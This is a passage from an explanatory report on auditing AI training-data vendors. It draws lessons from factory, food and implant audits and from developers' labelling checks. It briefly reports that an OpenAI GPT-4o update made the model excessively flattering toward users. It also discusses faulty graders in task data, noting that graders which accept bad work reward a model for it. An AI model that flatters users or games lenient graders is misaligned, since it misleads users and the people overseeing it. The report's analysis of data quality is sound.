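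Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts of the reform as one package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Two results hint that pay for accuracy and back-checks each helped. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped when pay for accuracy began, though the researchers did not randomise the timing. Auditors also seemed to report more accurately at plants under the old rules if they had recently been back-checked. The parts may also depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could take a higher fee and still invent the readings. Plants could still hire auditors known to be lenient if back-checks were the only change. A buyer that copies only the cheapest part is unlikely to get the full 80% improvement.

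About 30% of the plants in each group filed no audit report in the first year, and the results suggest that especially dirty plants were less likely to file. A buyer should treat a vendor's refusal to be audited as a bad sign in itself.

### What changes the number of violations an auditor records?

Clothing and consumer brands hire auditors to check whether their suppliers' factories follow rules on safety, hours and child labour. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits at almost 6,000 suppliers, all by one large auditing firm. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations. The study compared audits of the same supplier, so permanent differences between factories can't explain the results.

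| Difference between two audits | Change in violations recorded |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent pays instead of the buyer | 0.6 fewer |
| The team includes someone who has audited this supplier before | 0.3 fewer |
| The best-trained member has taken one more auditing course | 0.14 more |
| The team includes men and women instead of only men | nearly 0.5 more |
| The visit is unannounced | 0.2 more, which could be chance |

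These effects are much smaller than the gap in Gujarat, perhaps because the auditors worked for a large firm with a reputation to protect. The study had no back-checks, so a team that recorded more violations may have been more accurate or just stricter.

Training in how to audit made a difference, but graduate degrees had no clear effect. Managers at auditing firms told the researchers they assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, and that very few clients tried to influence the choice. A buyer could therefore ask for well-trained auditors who have not visited the vendor before, and would often get them.

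Auditors recorded fewer violations at each successive audit of a supplier, with about 2.8 fewer at the fourth audit than at the first. The counts alone don't show whether factories fixed their problems or learned what auditors look for.

### Three suppliers that passed

Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi, received a certificate under SA8000, a standard for safe and decent working conditions, on 20 August 2012. Three weeks later a fire there killed more than 250 people. According to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case*, a federal report found that the factory had no fire alarms, that its windows were barred and that two exits on the second floor were permanently locked.

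The Italian company RINA had issued the certificate without visiting the factory. It had subcontracted the inspection to a local firm, RI&CA, which the standard's accreditation body had not approved. Survivors said managers had forced them to lie to auditors under threat of dismissal. One worker told the Clean Clothes Campaign that fire extinguishers appeared only on days when auditors came.

RINA (2018) maintains that the factory met the standard when it was audited and that conditions had changed by the time of the fire, about two months later. It has declined to release the audit report, citing legal reasons. The worker's story and RINA's defence could both be true, because extinguishers put out for an audit would be there when the auditor checked. The factory's main customer, the German retailer KiK, had also relied on audits. In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Factory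 Fire in Karachi*, KiK describes auditing the factory four times until "no fire safety findings were left".

Pakistan's Supreme Court acquitted the two men convicted of starting the fire, as The Express Tribune's *Top court acquits two MQM workers* (2026) reports, though older accounts describe it as proven arson. Whatever started the fire, an audit should have established whether people could get out.

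The Peanut Corporation of America (PCA) sold peanut products to large food companies. *Food Safety Problems Slip Past Private Inspectors* (2009), a New York Times article reposted by the law firm Marler Clark, describes a March 2008 audit of PCA's plant in Georgia. PCA paid for the audit and knew the date. The auditor, an expert in fresh produce, had less than a day to inspect the whole plant and rated it "superior". He checked that PCA had a system for testing its products but did not ask for salmonella test results, which would have shown that the plant had already found the bacteria.

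The outbreak that followed caused more than 700 reported cases and, by official estimates, nine deaths. PCA's managers had also forged certificates for some shipments. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Peanut Company President Receives Largest Criminal Sentence in Food Safety Case*, these certificates declared food free of dangerous bacteria when it had never been tested or had tested positive. The company's former president received 28 years in prison.

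The auditor had a conflict of interest. He had approached the plant for its business and, according to Food Engineering's *FDA recalls continue on salmonella*, wrote to it that "we need to get your plant set up for any audit". But a different firm's audit gave the same plant 91 out of 100 even though an insurance company paid for it, so the source of the money wasn't the only problem. The price also limited what an auditor could find. The basic audit cost about $1,000, compared with $20,000 to $30,000 for the same firm's most thorough one.

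One customer, Nestlé, did better by sending its own auditors. In 2002 they found rodent droppings, insects and no plan for dealing with hazards such as salmonella at the Georgia plant. They found similar problems at PCA's Texas plant in 2006, and Nestlé USA rejected the supplier (CIDRAP News, *Lawmakers grill food companies over use of tainted ingredients*, 2009). The Georgia plant might have changed between 2002 and 2008, so this isn't a direct comparison of auditors. But Nestlé acted on its findings, while other customers kept buying from PCA even though they had an earlier audit report showing that it had no step designed to kill salmonella.

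Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, replaced approved silicone with a cheaper industrial kind. Its certifier, TÜV Rheinland, assessed the company's quality system and visited eight times between 1998 and 2008. According to a 2017 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland announced every visit and never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. French inspectors exposed the fraud in 2010.

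PIP's invoices might have shown that it was buying too little approved silicone for the number of implants it sold. But the Court ruled that certifiers had no general duty to check such records, test products or make surprise visits, although they had to act on signs of trouble. Of the three cases, PIP's is the most like a labeller secretly using a chatbot, because in both the supplier swaps an expensive input for a cheap one and the product looks the same.

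### Do surprise inspections find more?

There is some evidence from drug plants, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has inspected both with and without notice. American plants usually get no warning, while foreign plants have often had weeks to prepare. In 2014 and 2015, the FDA tried short-notice and unannounced inspections in India. The journalist Katherine Eban reported that the share of inspections leading to the FDA's most serious finding rose by almost 60%.

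That is a large increase, but the FDA did not choose at random which plants to inspect without warning. It was also paying closer attention to Indian drug makers after a major fraud case, which could explain part of the rise. Comparing American and foreign plants is even less useful. In 2025 the FDA said it found serious problems more than twice as often at foreign plants, although they had more warning. The most likely explanation is that the foreign plants were worse, and some of their problems were too big to hide in a few weeks.

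The labour audits suggest a smaller benefit from unannounced visits, which recorded about 3% more violations than visits with several weeks' notice. Short and colleagues could not rule out that the difference was due to chance.

Unannounced audits probably help more the faster a supplier can hide a fault. A manager can unlock a door or move a drum of silicone within an hour. Rewriting two years of purchase records so that they still match the bank statements and the sellers' own books is much harder, so an auditor can use records to find the faults that take longer to hide.

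### How could a buyer audit a labelling vendor?

There seems to be no published trial of audits at labelling vendors, so the 80% improvement in Gujarat doesn't predict how much audits would help in this market. But the evidence suggests how a buyer should set up an audit, if its contract allows one.

The buyer should choose the auditor, pay it a flat fee that covers the cost of the work, and forbid it from selling other services to the vendor. This removes the main conflict of interest, but a smaller one remains inside the buyer's company. The data team that picked the vendor may not want to hear that it chose badly, so another department should hire the auditor and receive the report.

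Developers that buy from the same vendor, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all did from Mercor, could pay for one audit together. After the peanut outbreak, Kellogg's chief executive asked for a similar arrangement, in which every food company could rely on a single government inspection. A shared audit would cost each buyer less, and the vendor couldn't easily refuse its largest customers. But the developers would have to hide their projects from one another, and a careless auditor would mislead all of them.

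#### Checking the auditor

Back-checks work well on facts. Suppose an auditor has to confirm the identity and qualifications of 100 labellers and invents the results for ten of them. If a second auditor repeats a random 20 of these checks, there is about a 90% chance that the sample will include at least one invented result. A labeller who never spoke to the first auditor can then say so, although some people will misremember, as they do in survey re-interviews.

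Back-checks work much less well on preferences than on chimney readings in Gujarat, because careful labellers often disagree, while two engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar readings. Suppose an auditor relabels pairs on which 83% of careful labellers would prefer the same response, but guesses on half of them. A careful back-checker would agree with this auditor about 61% of the time, and with a careful auditor about 72% of the time. Detecting that difference at the usual error rates takes about 160 back-checked pairs, so if 20% of the auditor's work is back-checked, the auditor would have to relabel nearly 800 pairs.

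The vendor also shouldn't choose which labellers the auditor sees. *Don't look now* (2026) describes a similar flaw in American rules for finding lead water pipes. Water companies must check a random sample of the pipes they believe are lead-free, but they draw the sample themselves, and nobody outside can verify that it was random. If a company can't get access to one pipe, it picks another, so it can avoid an address it would prefer not to dig up.

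The paper's remedy would suit a vendor that won't hand over its labellers' names. The vendor first makes a numbered list of everyone who worked on the job and sends the buyer a hash of it, which would reveal any later edits. Once the buyer has the hash, both sides use a public random number that neither controls, such as the next day's lottery result, to calculate which people to audit. If someone in the sample can't be reached, the auditor should record that and not accept a replacement.

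#### Surprise visits to people who work at home

An unannounced visit to a vendor's head office would reveal little about thousands of people labelling at home. The nearest equivalent for remote work is a video call to a labeller who is logged in and working. The auditor asks the labeller to join within a few minutes and checks their identity. The labeller then explains a choice they made earlier that day and judges two or three new pairs.

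If one account in ten is used by someone other than its owner, calling 29 accounts chosen at random gives a 95% chance of reaching at least one such account. The short notice matters because the owner of a rented account could pass the same check the next morning. Someone who misses a call may just have been away from their desk, so the auditor should try again before drawing conclusions. The vendor should also pay labellers for the time and warn them when they join the project that they may be called.

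Calls can catch false identities and missing expertise, but they are a poor test of how carefully someone works when nobody is watching. A careless labeller can start paying attention as soon as the call begins, so the buyer doesn't see the fault directly, as an auditor does when they find a locked fire exit. Hidden gold questions are a better test of effort.

An audit's findings can also go out of date. RINA's defence was that conditions changed within about two months, and a labelling team can change much faster, as when Scale AI's staff added 800 spammers to a project at once. On a six-week contract, the auditor could make five calls a week instead of making all 30 in the first week. If a tenth of the accounts changed hands halfway through, the remaining 15 calls would have a 79% chance of reaching at least one of those accounts.

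#### Raw records and hidden subcontractors

PCA's auditor confirmed that a testing system existed but didn't look at the results. An auditor of a labelling vendor could easily repeat this mistake by reading only the vendor's quality manual and a summary of its scores. It is safer to take the raw records directly from the vendor's software, including rejected labels, repeated attempts and closed accounts. Read-only access would let the auditor do this at any time without warning the vendor.

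The auditor can then compare records that the vendor keeps for different purposes, a check that might have exposed PIP. Suppose a vendor bills for 40,000 pairs, each judged by three people at ten minutes a judgement, for a total of 20,000 hours. If the payroll shows only 9,000, the labellers may have rushed, a chatbot may have done some of the work, or the vendor may not have paid people for all their time. The auditor can't tell which from the mismatch alone, but now has a specific question to ask the labellers.

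Payments can also reveal subcontracting. If the vendor pays another company, or sends the wages for 30 accounts to one bank account, somebody else may be hiring the labellers. The vendor should need the buyer's consent before it subcontracts any labelling, and the buyer should have the same audit rights over every subcontractor as over the vendor. The auditor should also need the buyer's consent to subcontract, since RINA's customers were relying on a firm they hadn't chosen. After the fire, the body behind SA8000 barred auditors from subcontracting in Pakistan.

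Informal subcontracting is harder to trace. The man who told AlgorithmWatch's reporters that he ran a team of workers would not appear in any vendor's financial records. The owner of a rented account can privately pass on part of the pay to whoever does the work.

Auditors also need to understand the work they audit. The Peanut Corporation of America's auditor didn't realise that peanuts could carry salmonella, and someone who knows only data security might not notice that a vendor's medical labellers lack medical knowledge. For specialist labels, the audit team should include someone who knows the subject as well as a trained auditor.

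Finally, the buyer should decide in advance what will happen if the auditor finds a fault. In Gujarat, the plants that cut their pollution were the ones that risked closure. A vendor has less to fear from a buyer than a factory has from its regulator. A large buyer can withhold payment or move its work elsewhere, but a small one may not be able to get an audit.

### What do SOC 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 9001 test?

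Labelling vendors often offer certificates as evidence of reliability. The three most common cover how a company protects its data or manages its work.

| Document | What the auditor examines | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | Controls over security and, if the vendor chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy | Whether labellers read the answers |
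| ISO 27001 certificate | How the company identifies and manages risks to its information | Whether the information is any good |
| ISO 9001 certificate | How the company sets quality goals, checks its work and corrects problems | Whether the goals suit preference data, and how many labels are careless |

A SOC 2 Type 1 report covers the design of a company's controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. A buyer should ask for a Type 2 report, read it in full, including any failures the auditor lists, and check that it covers the labelling platform as well as the vendor's office systems.

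Good security makes it harder for an intruder to alter labels or to steal the instructions and grading rules, as may have happened at Mercor. Processing integrity, one of the optional parts of SOC 2, comes closest to label quality. It concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately, so auditing it might reveal labels that went missing or changed between the labeller and the buyer, but not labels that the labeller chose at random.

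ISO 9001, a standard for quality management systems, doesn't set a maximum error rate for labels. A vendor could meet it with a well-documented but harmful goal, such as 97% agreement between labellers on pairs of responses that are close in quality. The breast implant maker PIP had an approved quality system while it was filling implants with the wrong silicone.

The vendor normally picks and pays the auditor for all three, as the plants did under Gujarat's old rules. An ISO 9001 certificate can still save a buyer some work, because a certified vendor should have records of its quality goals, internal audits, customer complaints and corrections. The buyer can ask for those records and check a few of the corrections against the raw labels.

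## How do AI developers check purchased data today?

Developers commonly test labellers before hiring them, read samples of the data they receive, and throw out poor early batches. Some Chinese developers now also train models on a vendor's data to see whether it was worth the money. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta published more about their checks in 2022 and 2023 than they do now. Instead of labels, developers can buy tasks that a program can grade, for example, but then they have to check that program.

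### From published pass marks to a few sentences

*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI chose about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Applicants took a test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked answers and wrote some of their own. OpenAI looked for people who matched its researchers on roughly 75% of the flags and rankings. The people it hired agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. A second group, from the same vendors, who had not taken the test, agreed on 77.3%. There is no sign that the test raised agreement, though it may have kept out people who were bad at other parts of the job.

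When Anthropic collected its HH-RLHF dataset, it spot-checked crowd workers' writing but didn't screen their labels for quality. It expected good writers to be good judges too, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Anthropic found afterward that the workers agreed with its researchers only about 63% of the time. Wu, Min and others later used this dataset to study bad labels, so the labels they started with were already noisy before any were reversed.

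Meta set a harder exam for the people who would label data for its Llama 2 model, as Touvron, Martin and colleagues describe in *Llama 2* (2023). In one of its four tests, candidates had to match Meta's own staff on more than 26 of 31 questions. If 95% of careful people would agree with the staff on each question, a careful candidate has about a 98% chance of passing. If only 83% would agree, the chance falls to 37%, and the test starts to select people who share Meta's tastes. Meta then collected more than a million comparisons in weekly batches. It also bought example answers, and found that training on different vendors' answers could produce markedly different models.

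Recent disclosures give much less detail. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (2025) mentions data from human trainers and rigorous filtering for quality but doesn't explain the filter. In Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (2025), the passage on crowd workers covers fair pay and safe working conditions but not the accuracy of their labels. NVIDIA's account of its two vendors is the main exception. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developer has released both all its human preference data and its collection methods.

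Developers may well check more than they did in 2022 but not disclose it, since publishing a pass mark helps cheaters prepare. But outsiders can no longer compare developers' standards.

Lambert describes parts of a typical purchase that the system cards leave out. The buyer and vendor first agree on long, detailed instructions. The early weekly batches are partly for calibration, and the buyer expects to discard more of them than of later ones. Vendors often discount the first batches to win customers. They also have a reason to assign their best people to these batches, so a buyer that checks only these may get worse labels after signing up for more.

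Some vendors have delivered what they promised only after a customer threatened legal or financial action. Others have listed customers they never worked with, so a buyer should contact a vendor's references directly. Lambert thinks developers probably spend millions of dollars on preference data that never goes into a finished model.

### Scripts, kickbacks and blacklists in China

Two long articles on the Chinese business site Huxiu describe a market in which the usual spot checks have failed. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), roughly "AI data companies on the rampage", covers what developers buy and how much they pay. *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), "The hidden world of large-model data", focuses on the abuses. Both rely heavily on unnamed insiders, and the second takes several of its figures from the newsletter that produced the first, so they don't independently confirm each other.

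The second article describes an order worth five million yuan, about $700,000, for 100,000 questions and answers on law, medicine and programming. The developer paid the main contractor 50 yuan an item. The contractor paid regional firms 30 yuan, and those firms paid campus agents 12 to 15 yuan. The students who did the work got between 1.5 and 3 yuan, or 3% to 6% of the original price.

Developers can usually inspect only 3% to 5% of a delivery, so the subcontractors polished the first 5% and filled in the rest with scripts. This works only if inspectors start at the top of the file. If the developer draws three items at random from the whole delivery, the chance that all three come from the polished part is about 1 in 8,000. An expert who reads a scripted answer about medicine will probably notice a problem, but a scripted preference label looks like any other, so an expert has to relabel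 several dozen pairs to detect the scripting.

Other vendors sell machine-generated data as expert work. Jinyan Su, a researcher quoted in the article, writes that many small vendors sell almost only this kind of data, and that a person gives it a quick look at most. Some vendors have run leading foreign models in bulk and sold the resulting chains of reasoning as premium data.

The buyers' own staff sometimes had little reason to object. One purchasing manager said that the year's data budget had already been approved and that buying more data could hardly make the results worse, although consistently biased labels can do so. Vendors have also reportedly promised shares or a cut of the revenue to people who influence purchases, and anyone who accepts can undermine the checks they run.

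Even honest buyers struggle to judge data quality. They often inspect the data by eye or train a very small model on it. One developer may praise a batch that another finds useless, and both could be right, because data helps a model most where that model is weak.

Developers have reacted by calculating the return on their purchases, running ablations on one vendor's data at a time, and blacklisting vendors whose data is poor. Huxiu describes the bans as permanent, which is a heavy penalty to base on a noisy test. If a developer runs ablations on ten good vendors, and each has a 5% chance of a misleadingly bad result, there is about a 40% chance that the developer will ban at least one of them.

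Ablations can also lead a developer to choose the wrong vendors. Some Chinese data companies sell questions drawn from the same sources as a public benchmark, or reworded from the benchmark itself. If the developer tests the data on that benchmark, it will look excellent even if it makes the model no more useful. The developer needs to test with prompts that no vendor has seen and, for preference data, to have people it trusts judge the answers.

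The largest buyers are also reorganising. Wallstreetcn's *继Seed、Flow后，字节又成立一个AI一级部门，直指「数据」* reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has merged several teams into one department that sets data standards, buys data and evaluates its quality. More than a thousand people evaluate data for ByteDance's video model Seedance alone. According to Huxiu's *中国AI最有权力的数据掌舵人* (2026), Tencent put its chief AI scientist in charge of its data department to get evaluation results back to the data teams faster. People who train the model know what data it needs, but ByteDance's new department has to judge the data it bought itself.

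### Employing labellers or investing in a vendor

A developer can avoid the chain of subcontractors by having its own staff label data. Half of the core researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek do so, according to its founder, Liang Wenfeng, who calls this the company's most important work at present (Jin, 2026, *大模型加速落地背后，数据标注竞争正在升级*). Researchers understand the task and care whether the model improves, but they are expensive and can't substitute for nurses, lawyers or the general public.

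Employees can be careless too. At some Chinese developers, whole research groups label data while they wait for computing time, and a researcher who is thinking about the next experiment may rush. An industry insider told Huxiu that large internet companies promote people for papers and new architectures, while those who clean data struggle to get credit. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that employees with these incentives will put less effort into careful labelling and more into the work that is rewarded.

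Some developers recruit outside experts without a vendor. TMTPost's *大厂集体开启AI兼职众包时代* describes large Chinese companies doing this in late 2026. It mentions a lawyer who posted online about a 100-yuan payment from Tencent. The developer knows who applied, but it takes over the vendor's job of checking identities, catching chatbot use and dealing with complaints.

Investing in a vendor may give a developer access to the vendor's records and some influence over its work. Alibaba was reportedly about to lead an investment of around $300 million in UniPat, a Chinese start-up that sells training data and evaluations, at a valuation of $2.5 billion. Even if Alibaba supplied all the money, it would own only about 12%. If UniPat saved a million dollars by giving Alibaba lower-quality data, Alibaba's share of that saving would be at most about $120,000, far less than Alibaba had overpaid for the data.

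Meta's researchers had doubts about Scale AI's data even after Meta made a large investment in the company. The investment also gave Google and OpenAI a reason to leave Scale. When a vendor's other big customers leave, they stop checking its data. The investor's own staff may hesitate to report bad labels because their employer wants to protect the vendor's value.

### AI judges and ordinary users

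Lambert writes that many teams new to RLHF skip human labels and use AI feedback or a ready-made reward model instead. An AI judge is cheap and avoids some problems with human labelers, who can get bored or rent out their accounts. It is also more stable than a changing workforce of thousands, so a sample of its choices better represents the rest. If trusted people label 1,000 random pairs and agree with the judge on 70% of them, the agreement rate across all pairs is probably within three percentage points of 70%.

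The developer still needs those 1,000 careful human labels, and needs new ones whenever it changes the judge or the kind of prompt. An average can also hide a subject on which the judge is very unreliable. The judge's mistakes are consistent, so they do more harm than the random mistakes of a tired labeller.

Chatbot users sometimes see two answers and pick one, or click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They are unpaid, so they can't earn anything by faking effort, but they also have no reason to read both answers in full. Lambert reproduces a choice that ChatGPT once offered him between two answers with very similar content, and a click on such a pair gives the developer very little information.

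Users also reward answers that please them. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model flatter people excessively. *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that changes in the update weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. A developer can't easily test how carefully its users rate answers, because frequent gold questions and repeated questions would annoy them. Anyone can also try to influence the results by opening enough accounts.

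### Buying tasks that come with a grader

Chinese developers increasingly buy tasks instead of labels. Each task consists of a job for the model, a simulated workplace to do it in, and a verifier that scores the result. Entering invoices in an expenses system is easy to score because the amounts and dates either match the invoices or don't.

Huxiu contrasts this with a task in which a boss writes only that he wants to go to Shanghai next week to see someone. The model has to work out whom and when from messages and a calendar. A program can confirm that the model sent an email, but the email may have gone to the wrong person, and the convenience of the schedule is partly a matter of taste. Vendors hire experts to split such judgements into scoring rules, 40 or 50 for some tasks and over 100 for others. The buyer then has to know whether the experts wrote the rules carefully, because one bad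 rule affects the scoring of every attempt the model makes at that task.

An audit of SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark, found many faulty graders that expert reviewers had missed. The benchmark contains 500 problems from real software projects. The model gets a description of a problem, changes the code, and passes if a set of automatic tests accepts the result. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 candidate problems, with three engineers per problem, and remove those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions.

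Progress on the set later slowed, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were the cause. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviews found material faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

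Most of these faults caused the tests to reject correct work. In 49 problems, the tests required details that a good solution didn't need. One required a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned. In another 26, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. A reviewer who compares the tests with the original programmer's solution may see nothing wrong, because the two match. The fault becomes obvious when somebody solves the problem differently, and o3's failed attempts helped the engineers find such faults.

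OpenAI examined only problems that had given the model trouble, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set. The 82 faulty problems it found mean that at least 16.4% of the 500 are faulty. Choosing problems this way also tends to miss graders that accept bad work, because they don't make a model fail and their problems would rarely have been among the 138. In training, such graders do more damage than overly strict ones, because they reward the model for bad work.

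OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested, including Anthropic's and Google's, could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions from memory. It stopped reporting scores on the set and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. According to the news site NeuronFeed, OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro and found serious faults in about 30% of its 731 public tasks.

Thorough inspection is easier to justify for tasks than for labels because tasks cost much more. The most elaborate workplace data in China sells for about 10,000 yuan ($1,400) an item. Suppose a check by one engineer costs $100 and catches any fault, and a faulty task is worthless. By Deming's rule, checking every task pays if more than 7% are faulty. If six engineers check each task, the threshold rises to 43%.

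A buyer could start by having one engineer solve the task from its description alone and run the solution through the grader. The engineer then submits a few deliberately bad solutions to see whether the grader accepts any. The buyer can use the larger panel only for tasks where the grader's result looks wrong.

### What laws and standards ask for

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act comes closest to a legal duty to have good labels. It requires the data for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors, and the company has to manage how it labels the data. *大模型竞争进入下半场* (Yao, 2026) describes the article as requiring error-free data once the rules take effect in 2027, which is stricter than the actual wording. The article sets no maximum error rate and doesn't define what counts as an error when careful people disagree.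 It covers high-risk uses such as screening job applicants, so training a general-purpose chatbot doesn't in itself bring a developer under it.

Developers of general-purpose models have a separate duty under the Act to document their training data, including where it came from and how they selected it. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers (2025) includes a form for this, where they also describe how they annotated the data. A developer could complete the form by describing its vendors and instructions, without reporting how often labellers agreed or how many failed a check. Regulators can ask to see the documentation, but the developer doesn't have to publish it.

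ISO/IEC 5259, a series of international standards on data quality for machine learning, gives more practical guidance. It covers how to measure and manage data quality and how to prepare data, including labelling. It is voluntary, and each organisation chooses the measures and targets that suit its purpose, so it leaves the same gap as ISO 9001.

Neither the Act nor the standard requires a developer to show that its preference labels came from people who read the answers. A buyer that wants this evidence from a vendor has to ask for it in the contract.
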